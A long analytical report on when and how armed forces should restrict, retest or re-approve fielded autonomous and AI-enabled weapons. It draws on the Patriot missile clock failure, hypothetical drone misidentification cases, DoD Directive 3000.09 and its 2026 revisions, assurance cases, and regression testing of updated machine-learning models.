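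The rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure. The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times contain the same error, it cancels out when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when engineers modified the old software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time. They did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error remained. The incomplete change had created a fault that mattered only because the operating context had also changed.

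The third change was in the information the Army had. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after 8 hours of continuous running.

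Project officials told GAO that the Patriot would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift was proportional to running time, so the 20 per cent shift after 8 hours in the Israeli data implied a limit of 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

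Officials corrected the fault and released modified software on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them a software change was coming. The office did not say how long a "very long" run time was. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detail.

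On the evening of 25 February, a Scud struck an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base there, did not engage the missile. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so it must have started by 21 February, the day of the vague warning. GAO estimates that its range gate had shifted 687 metres, five times the limit for tracking. Skeel puts the shift at more than half a kilometre, which better fits the Scud speed that GAO gives. *Casualty management* (1999), an article in a military medical journal, adds that 110 people went to hospital and that the dead made up more than a third of all US soldiers killed in the war. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

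Crews could correct the problem at any time by turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the message had told them to do this at least every 8 hours, each battery would have been out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time.

A reboot would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the barracks, because a battery that tracks a missile can still miss it. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO found that two principal documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70 per cent of Scuds.

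### What a unit can do before a fix exists

A limit on the Patriot's continuous running time would have been an interim restriction, and it would have needed no new software.

For a system like the surveillance-and-strike drone, a commander can restrict the area of operation, the types of target or the mode. These limits keep part of the capability in use, but they work only if they cover the conditions in which the fault occurs. Forbidding the autonomous mode would help little if operators were approving the same misidentified vehicles as targets in the ordinary mode.

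Kwik considers how broadly commanders need to restrict a system when nobody yet knows the cause of its errors. In the clothing case, he imagines four platoon commanders who know only that the drones have been misidentifying local civilians. Commander A stops using the drone. Commander B orders extra surveillance and uses the drone only where no local civilians are present. Commander C keeps it for defence, for example against enemy counterattacks in places without local civilians. Kwik considers all three responses reasonable. Commander D permits a flight once someone has confirmed that no civilians nearby are wearing distinctive clothing. Although clothing is the cause, Kwik calls this response unreasonable because D is guessing, since the reports so far link the errors to the local population but not to what people wear.

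Kwik's rule is to act on the broadest plausible explanation until better evidence narrows it down. This seems right for the first days, when a wrong guess could kill people. But if the evidence is slow to arrive, acting on an explanation as broad as "something to do with the local population" could keep the drone out of use across a whole province for months. Units that impose a broad restriction therefore have good reason to send their logs to the engineers quickly.

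Rollback, the return to an earlier approved version, is useful when an update introduced the fault. It would not have helped in either of Kwik's cases, because the flaws were there from the start. Rollback can also remove changes the unit needs. Older Patriot software might have avoided the mismatch between the two time calculations, but it would have lacked the changes engineers had made to deal with Scuds.

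Sometimes the only safe course is to suspend use. Kwik recommends this for the targeting adviser, since officers would know that it was sometimes unreliable but not when. If engineers then discovered that urgent wording was the cause, the force could reinstate the adviser with a list of words to avoid. Kwik prefers to retire it pending extensive tests, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or enthusiasm. His preference seems well founded, especially since officers under pressure are unlikely to remember the list.

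Other units need a warning even if they have had no incident. Kwik notes that commanders should act on a fault in colleagues' drones if their own drones run the same algorithm. The Patriot message shows how specific such a warning must be. Users need to know the conditions in which the fault appears, the point at which it becomes dangerous and what to do until it is fixed. If engineers are unsure exactly where that point is, they can give a cautious estimate and revise it later.

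### False alarms and the cost of withdrawal

A force that suspended a system after every reported error would soon have few systems left in use, and units might stop reporting errors in order to keep theirs. Suppose a ministry has accepted a rate of one error per 1,000 engagements for a drone, and ten units together make 3,000 engagements a month. They would have about three errors a month even if the drone performed exactly as approved.

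The ministry could set a threshold in advance. If it ordered a reassessment after seven errors in a month, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3 months out of 100. If the true error rate tripled, the ministry would have about a 79 per cent chance of catching the change in the first month.

Medical researchers similarly decide in advance what should make them consider stopping a trial. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a vein treatment for multiple sclerosis, set thresholds for the number of serious adverse events. The threshold was two events when 13 to 27 patients had joined, and ten when 158 to 177 had. Each was chosen so that reaching it would make the investigators at least 90 per cent sure that the true rate exceeded 4 per cent.

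Armed forces can borrow the idea of deciding beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to explain an incident away. Brian Hudson (2026) objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the United States has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. But a numerical threshold suits minor errors better than lethal ones. With a tripled error rate, the drone would make nine wrong engagements in an average month, and civilians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part. For an error that may have killed civilians, a single credible report should be enough for a temporary restriction, even if a full suspension needs more evidence.

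Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. Troops who lose a defensive system may die in an attack that it would have stopped, and a unit without its drone may turn to a less precise weapon. Kwik accepts that the right response depends partly on how critical the system is to the operation, and that tracking civilian harm after every attack could divert surveillance aircraft and staff from other work. These drawbacks are a reason to choose the narrowest restriction that covers every plausible cause, and to ask how long it will last. They are a much weaker reason for doing nothing, since some restrictions have few drawbacks.

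US commanders in the Gulf had to weigh a similar risk when they refused the data recorders. They feared that the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown, which could have been fatal during a Scud attack. Their fear was understandable, but they could have tried a recorder on one battery during a quiet period, or asked the Israelis whether theirs had caused any shutdowns.

Commanders also have to decide when to lift a restriction. Incidents will probably stop once the drones no longer fly where the fault occurs, so a month without incidents under the restriction is no evidence that the drones are safe without it. A unit that wants full use of its drones again may still take it as proof that the problem has gone.

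## Reassessment after a change of policy

A new policy can make a system's approval out of date even if the machine, its crew and its enemy have not changed. In the United States, the policy most likely to have this effect is DoD Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September. By 5 December no report of a new version had appeared, so the January 2023 text is still the latest known version.

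### The directive from 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed the 2023 text, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) described as the first major update. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found more clarification than change. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, as Breaking Defense reported, and gained a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to advise on reviews. Few fielded systems can have needed reassessment because of the new wording alone,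 though a more ambitious revision could affect many.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises the 2023 text of the directive, which classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, though if it is operator-supervised, a person can watch and halt the engagement.

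Engineers must design all of these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the setting. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't require that, and it doesn't prohibit weapons that select their own targets. Anyone working out what a policy change means should therefore start from the clauses rather than public statements about them.

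The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check again that it works as intended and still has its safety features. The surveillance-and-strike drone would therefore need retesting if its recognition model were retrained, even if its airframe and controls stayed the same.

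Some weapons also need the senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the weapon must still be tested.

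An earlier approval lapses under the variant clause if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. A new policy could change a weapon's missions, environments and targets without any modification to the weapon itself. It is debatable whether an unmodified weapon counts as a "variant", but the clause would achieve little if a force could avoid it by leaving the software unchanged.

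### The changes of 2026

In January, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says this policy implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

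The January policy concerned contracts and did not amend the directive. But a vendor's terms can limit how a system is used, and evaluators may have relied on them. If the terms ruled out autonomous weapons, nobody had much reason to test the model in one. Removing the terms makes that use possible without adding any evidence that it is safe.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. Agencies must then bring their other policies into line. The memorandum also rescinds its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and the associated guidance. It contains no instruction to re-examine systems already in service.

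The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This covers part of what the NATO researchers mean by human control, but it omits whether operators have enough time to review targets. An operator with four drones and a working abort button might meet the definition while approving targets without looking at them. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help with reassessment, because it would make it harder for a vendor's update to change a fielded system unnoticed.

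The timetable is odd because the new directive was due a month before the methods that testers might use to apply it. The memorandum gives officials 120 days to submit these standard methods for testing national-security AI.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published three months later, Vincent (2026) reported on plans for a new drone command but did not mention a revised directive. The department could have issued one without announcing it, since the law only requires it to notify Congress of a change within 30 days. The memorandum ordered an update but did not suspend the existing directive, so programme managers should keep to the 2023 rules unless the department tells them otherwise.

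### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information. Besides the notice of changes to the directive, it requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A newer provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, giving the reason, the system and the expected duration. This duty also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

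A unit could use a weapon for most of a month before Congress learned that nobody had completed the senior review. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, discussing legislation on military AI, told Responsible Statecraft that Congress should have to vote before such systems go into use, because waivers subject only to reporting give the president too much freedom. A vote would be a stronger check, but it could take longer than an urgent need allows. The required duration still gives the people who manage the weapon a date by which someone must complete the review, renew the waiver or stop using the system.

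The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Operators would need a way to intervene, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision on "ultimate human responsibility". The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

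Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. If the committee's text became law, the Pentagon could no longer relax those parts of the directive by itself. The requirement to keep targeting records could also force a redesign of older systems that don't keep them. Much of the testing oversight would fall to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. With stricter rules and fewer testers, systems might well wait longer for testing, receive more waivers, or both.

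### Tracing a policy change to fielded systems

To find out which systems a new policy affects, a force has to follow the links from each rule to the decisions that depend on it. Engineers call this traceability. The work has four steps, which programme staff can largely prepare before the new policy arrives.

The first step is to list every clause that differs between the old and new policies. The definitions and exemptions need as much attention as the rules, because a changed definition can alter the effect of clauses whose wording is unchanged. The list should include documents that the new policy rescinds and record whether each change tightens the policy, loosens it or only alters the wording.

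Next, staff find the requirements and approvals that rest on each clause. The table shows what this might involve for the 2023 directive.

| Clause | What rests on it | What to check if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of autonomy | The class of each weapon, and so whether it needed senior review | Whether any weapon changes class |
| Appropriate human judgment | The operator's task, display and training | Whether the operator's present role still meets the rule |
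| Realistic testing | Test plans and acceptance results | Whether the results cover every use that the new text permits |
| Retesting after a change of operating state | The release of software updates | Which updates could now reach units without a test |
| Senior review and variant clause | Permission to develop and field the weapon | Which approvals assumed the old wording |
| Waiver | The use of weapons that skipped the review | When each waiver ends and what follows it |

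Legal reviews, contracts, standing orders and agreements with host countries lie outside the directive, but they may also be based on the assumption that a weapon belongs to a certain class or that commanders will use it only in a certain way.

In the third step, staff should reclassify each mode of each system separately, considering how units use it as well as what the manual describes. A single label for the surveillance-and-strike drone, for example, would hide the difference between its two modes.

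Officials then decide what to do with each system. They can keep it as it is if it complies with the new rule and the evidence covers the uses the rule allows. If the evidence covers only some of those uses, they can restrict the system to them. They need to redesign the system if it cannot comply, or cannot do its job under an acceptable restriction. If a redesign would take too long or cost too much, they should withdraw the system.

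The directive names the officials who first approve a weapon, and they or their successors are the obvious people to decide whether that approval still stands. A programme office can prepare the list, but it has an interest in finding that nothing needs to change.

A change that loosens a rule is easier to miss than one that tightens it. A tighter rule puts some units in breach, and an inspector can find them. When a rule is loosened, every unit that complied before still complies, so there is no new violation to report. Problems arise later, when units start doing what the old rule prohibited.

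### When a new definition makes a weapon autonomous

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive gives examples of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not make clear how tightly bound a group must be. The article describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the definition leaves it uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them one by one.

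Suppose the brigade's swarm is fielded as a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator is considered to have selected the formation, and the drones only find its members. A revised directive then specifies that a target group ceases to exist once its members separate. Under that directive, the swarm is an autonomous weapon when it hunts for scattered tanks, even though its software has not changed.

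The new definition would have a practical reason. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks, possibly including friendly ones, may also be in that area. The drones can recognise a type of tank, but they may be unable to tell whether a particular tank belonged to the formation. The swarm therefore attacks tanks that resemble the ones the operator chose, which may not be the same tanks.

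When staff trace the definition, they find that the swarm was exempt from senior review, so it never received an approval that they could now reconsider. They also find that the testers used formations that stayed together, and that operators learned to mark a formation on a map but not to predict what the swarm does when it breaks up.

The senior review is meant to happen before development and again before fielding, but this weapon has already been fielded. The sensible course is to hold the fielding review now and restrict the swarm in the meantime. Commanders could require it to break off when a formation scatters, if the software allows this. If it doesn't, they could limit the time between the last sighting and the swarm's arrival. With a limit of five minutes, a tank could have moved no more than 2.5 kilometres, and the circle would shrink to about 20 square kilometres, a sixteenth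 of its former size. The circle would then contain fewer other vehicles that the swarm could confuse with the tanks, although this would not restore the operator's choice of individual tanks.

For a lasting fix, engineers could require each drone to get a new target selection from the operator after the formation breaks up. The swarm would then be semi-autonomous again, though it would need a working link at that moment. If the enemy usually jams the link, officials would have to either approve and test the swarm as an autonomous weapon or stop using it this way.

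Reclassifying the swarm obliges senior officials to look at whether anyone has tested how it selects tanks that no operator has seen in their new positions. The swarm is no more dangerous than before, since it was already selecting tanks this way.

Other definitions could reclassify different systems. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to engage. The Altius would probably count as autonomous under a definition based on what a weapon can do, but would not under one based on what the force authorises it to do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider change, treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Some decision-support systems could then come under the directive for the first time, with no record of the tests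 it requires.

### When a looser rule permits an untested use

In the second example, the surveillance-and-strike drone is approved to use its autonomous mode only over open desert. A new policy lets commanders use the mode wherever the law of armed conflict allows an attack. A commander wants to use it over a town where enemy trucks are hidden.

In tests on a large number of civilian vehicles in the desert, the drone's software had wrongly matched about 1 in 1,000 with the target profile. In autonomous mode, a wrong match can lead the drone to attack civilians. About ten civilian vehicles pass through the desert area during a twenty-minute mission, so the chance of at least one wrong match is about 1 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰). In the town, 1,000 vehicles pass in the same time, so even if the software is just as accurate there, the chance rises to about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

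The software may well be less accurate in the town, where delivery trucks and partly hidden vehicles are common. Bringing the risk back down to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. To claim that rate with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three, testers would have to show the software roughly 300,000 civilian vehicles without a wrong match. Shortening the mission or choosing an hour with little traffic would reduce the requirement, but testers would still need evidence from towns.

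The variant clause should apply, because the environment is substantially different from the one that officials approved. The duty to retest after a change of operating state does not apply, because the drone's state has not changed. A commander who reads only the new policy would miss both points. The old desert restriction had protected people from an untested use, and the order that lifted it should have replaced it with an interim restriction on each system that had been tested only in the desert.

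The drone could still fly over the town in its ordinary mode if each operator had only one aircraft and enough time to examine every match. At 1,000 vehicles in twenty minutes, the operator would see about one wrong proposal per mission along with the correct ones. The operator could manage that if the wrong proposal did not arrive at the same time as three others.

An approval could avoid much of this confusion by recording the tested conditions separately from those that policy allowed. When the policy changes, staff can see at once which newly permitted uses have no supporting evidence.

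### How fast the rules should change

The White House presents faster adoption as a matter of safety as well as advantage. It argues in its memorandum that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians, but that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations held back the most advanced tools. It adds that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises that fielded systems will be robust, steerable and controllable. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave NOTUS a further reason to revise policy often, saying that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

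Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision could compress TEVV or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and that friendly fire or civilian deaths would follow. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused both by weapons and by the target recommendations of decision-support systems. He set a deadline of 26 June for a reply. The week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet received one.

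Gallego also makes a strategic argument in his letter. American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly through their airspace. If an autonomous weapon killed a host country's civilians, that country's government might withdraw its permission. An enemy could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. If Gallego is right, faster fielding could reduce American military reach. He gives no example of an incident that had this result, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger at all.

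The two sides are closer than they sound. The memorandum requires TEVV, and Gallego does not oppose autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The two sides disagree about which reviews are "unnecessary barriers", a phrase the memorandum does not define. A 90-day deadline for rewriting the policy does not by itself shorten any test, but a revision would reduce testing if it dropped the duty to retest or let old approvals cover new environments. Those are the clauses to look for when the text appears.

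Even then, outsiders will have difficulty judging the effect. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which systems depend on a changed clause.

The department can save time without testing less by keeping a list of the approvals that depend on each clause of the policy. Staff could then identify the affected systems within days of a revision, and reuse the list at each annual review. They could also use it to work out which host governments to inform. Gallego asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons that the United States fields in their territory or moves through it. A government that agreed to host a semi-autonomous weapon has good reason to expect notice if the department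 reclassifies it as autonomous or allows uses that the two countries never discussed.

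## Deciding how much to redesign and retest

Once officials know that a fielded system needs work, they have to decide how much of the original engineering and testing to repeat. Repeating everything may leave troops with the old fault, or without the system, for months, but repeating too little may mean fielding a fix that has a new fault. Engineers usually try to find out which earlier results a change undermines and repeat only the work behind those results. This approach is effective for conventional software but much less so for software that learns from data.

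### Change-impact analysis

Engineers call this method change-impact analysis. Suppose the designers of the surveillance-and-strike drone write an update that holds a second target proposal until the operator has dealt with the first.

The engineers first describe the update, including what it should not affect. It changes when a proposal appears on the screen, but should not affect how the drone flies or recognises vehicles.

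They then trace the change to the requirements it affects and to the evidence that the drone met them. Two requirements depend on when a proposal appears. The operator must have a minute to judge it, and the picture must be recent. The evidence consists of timed trials with operators and measurements of the delay between camera and screen.

The third step is to mark the test evidence that no longer applies. In the operator trials, people saw each proposal as soon as the software made it, so the results do not show how well they judge a proposal that has been waiting. The recognition and flight tests seem unaffected. Testers therefore repeat only the operator trials and the delay measurements, which is far less work than testing the whole drone again.

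This saving depends on a complete trace, and a trace can miss interactions between parts. While the second proposal waits, the drone has to keep the vehicle in view. It may circle for longer, burn more fuel or drift towards the edge of its area, and the original flight tests did not cover this. When parts share a clock, a radio link or one person's attention, testers have reason to distrust the trace and should test the whole system together, even if the change looks small.

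A list of every calculation that used the time would have shown the Patriot's engineers which conversions they had missed. Designers can also make later traces more reliable by limiting how parts of a system affect one another. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, which separates critical from noncritical software.

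### Assurance cases

A trace shows which test results a change affects, but not how much those results mattered to the original approval. An assurance case can show that. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the Pentagon's AI office, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The broad claim at the top of each case is that the system, if used within the limits set for it, will do its job and pose no unacceptable risk at any stage of its life. Narrower claims support this one, and each needs its own evidence.

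For the drone, the supporting claims might be:

- Recognition: the software mistakes civilian vehicles for targets no more often than the approved rate.
- Limits: the drone attacks only inside the area and period that planners set.
- Operator: a person can check each proposal and catch a wrong one in the time available.
- Abort: in ordinary mode, the operator can still stop an attack after approving it.
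- Prediction: crews know what the drone will do in each mode.

When something changes, reviewers remove the evidence that no longer holds and see which claims are left without support, though those claims may still be true. Sometimes the argument fails even though the evidence is still accurate. For example, a test may have shown that a drone obeys an abort command within a second. If the enemy learns to jam the link, that result still holds when the link works, but it no longer shows that the operator can stop an attack.

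Assurance cases have weaknesses of their own. Participants in the workshops behind *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) said it was hard to find objective criteria for accepting a case, which would ideally lead any two auditors to the same verdict. Auditors also need to know safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide the parts that reveal their designs. Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. A case can therefore show officials that the evidence no longer supports the operator claim, but they still have to decide how many new trials are needed to support it again.

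### Four changes to the drone

The table applies this to four possible changes. The third is a response to jamming. After the operator approves a vehicle as a target, software guides the drone through the last part of its approach, even if the link fails. The approval levels assume that the drone is American and went through senior review before fielding.

| Change | Claims touched | Dimensions of control affected | Tests to repeat | Level of approval |
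|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permitted area, inside the old one | Limits; recognition, if the traffic differs | Ability to influence the system (increased) | Whether the drone loads the new boundary and stays inside it | The commander, who can already tighten limits |
| Retrained image classifier | Recognition, operator, prediction | Understanding of the system; ability to predict behaviour; time, if proposals increase | All recognition tests; operator trials that include the new version's mistakes | The test authority; senior review if the algorithm differs substantially |
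| Automated final guidance | Abort, operator, limits, prediction | Freedom of choice; ability to influence the system; time; ability to predict behaviour | Whether the drone stays with the approved vehicle or breaks off; loss of link at each stage; operator trials; the whole system together | New senior review and legal review |
| New class of target | Recognition, operator, prediction, and the scope of the whole case | Understanding of the situation and of the system; time; ability to predict behaviour | Recognition of old and new classes and of civilian vehicles that resemble them; operator trials | New senior review and legal review |

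The amount of new code is a poor guide to how much retesting a system needs. For example, adding automated final guidance to a drone could leave its image classifier unchanged, but it moves the operator's last effective decision to an earlier moment. An operator who sees a child step out from behind the targeted truck after that moment may be unable to stop the attack. Testers would also have to find out whether the drone can switch to a similar vehicle nearby, which could lead it to attack a target that nobody approved.

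The recognition test results may not hold even in the narrower area, because they gave an average error rate for the whole of the old one. If the narrower area contains the one busy road, civilian vehicles will make up a larger share of what the drone encounters, and the average will understate the risk.

Other countries would assign the approvals differently, but a similar principle applies. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) scales its technical scrutiny of uncrewed aircraft to their technical characteristics, their intended use and the risk they pose to people's lives.

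### Why learned components resist partial retesting

A programmer who changes the drone's display can usually list the other code that depends on it. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network, because it uses the same weights to recognise every kind of vehicle. Training that corrects one mistake adjusts weights that many other answers depend on.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) warns that machine learning often breaks traceability at the level of detailed software requirements. An engineer can trace the requirement "recognise enemy trucks in dust" to the model as a whole, but not to a part of it that could be tested separately. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Pentagon, adds that testers cannot infer how a black-box system will behave in scenarios they have not tried.

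Researchers have measured how often updates cause "negative flips", which are items the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had to learn additional classes, much as the drone would for a new kind of target. The researchers trained one model on some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and another on a larger set of classes, then tested both on the original classes.

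With no special precautions, the error rate on the original classes rose from 25.55 to 28.40 per cent. The rise was less than 3 percentage points because, although 9.15 per cent of the images went from right to wrong, the new model also corrected about 6.3 per cent. In another comparison, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but 6.14 per cent of the images still went from right to wrong. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed these new errors.

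Ricci and colleagues attribute part of the problem to crowding. As a model learns more classes, the margins between them shrink, so a slight shift can push an image across a boundary. Their training method protects the margins of the old classes. In the first comparison it cut negative flips to about 6 per cent, which reduced but did not remove the need for complete retesting.

The language models that some decision-support systems rely on also regress when updated. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across five updates within the same model families. They made each model always choose its most probable next word, so that random variation would not affect the results. On one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to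 125 problems that the old versions had solved. On a second set, they failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 that the old versions had solved. Every update therefore broke at least 8 per cent of the earlier successes on the first set and more than 5 per cent on the second.

Partial retesting would be safer if testers could predict which inputs a system would start to fail on after an update. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as low confidence from the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of changed probability helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No sign was best for every task or every update.

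These rates are not reliable estimates for a military system, because the language models were far smaller than today's leading ones and neither study involved target recognition. But both studies found that an update can improve average performance while breaking things that used to work, and nothing about a drone's classifier suggests it would be different.

For the drone, a sensible rule is to run all the recorded test images through both versions after every retraining and examine each negative flip. This needs computers but no aircraft, so testers have little reason to shorten it. They can save effort on flights and operator trials, where a trace is more reliable. The kind of flip matters more than the number. The unit loses some targets if the new version misses ten trucks that the old one found, but a version that starts to match one type of bus may kill the passengers.

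### What JSP 936 requires after a change

When engineers update an AI model, for example with new training data, the UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour. The ministry says these regression tests should rule out effects such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one ability while learning another. Users must take part in testing updates and retrained systems, so a test on recorded images alone would not be enough.

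Some of the duties apply even when the model hasn't changed. If the context of use changes, officials must re-examine how people exercise control and whether lines of responsibility are still clear. If engineers substantially modify the computer or other system that hosts the AI, they must show that it still performs satisfactorily. For example, a classifier moved to a new processor may give the same answers more slowly, which could use up some of the drone operator's minute. Units must also monitor the AI's performance and its surroundings.

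JSP 936 is also clearer than most of the lifecycle models about who decides. Staff must repeat the ethical risk assessment when a material change to a project's scope or outputs alters its overall risk. The resulting risk rating determines who approves the project. Individual defence organisations can handle minor and moderate risks, but critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains once safeguards are working, so overestimating the safeguards could leave the decision on a serious change with someone too junior. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the force must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

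The policy does not define a "material" or "substantive" change or set a deadline for any of this work. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and older systems need only follow it as far as possible. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the duties of monitoring and continued assurance are not yet written into concrete contract terms. If its contract gives it no rights to the supplier's model and data, a ministry may be unable to run the regression tests. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary concerns had already kept testers from seeing how several American systems worked.

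### Approving a range of changes in advance

If every retraining needs a new approval, engineers may save up fixes or avoid making them. Medical regulators have faced the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer significantly changes a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead include a plan for future changes in its original submission. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

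The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few changes and to show in a table which parts of the protocol apply to each.

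In one of the FDA's examples, software detects possible cancers during optical imaging. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If retraining makes the software 20 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy in tests, the manufacturer only has to document the change. It needs a new submission to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

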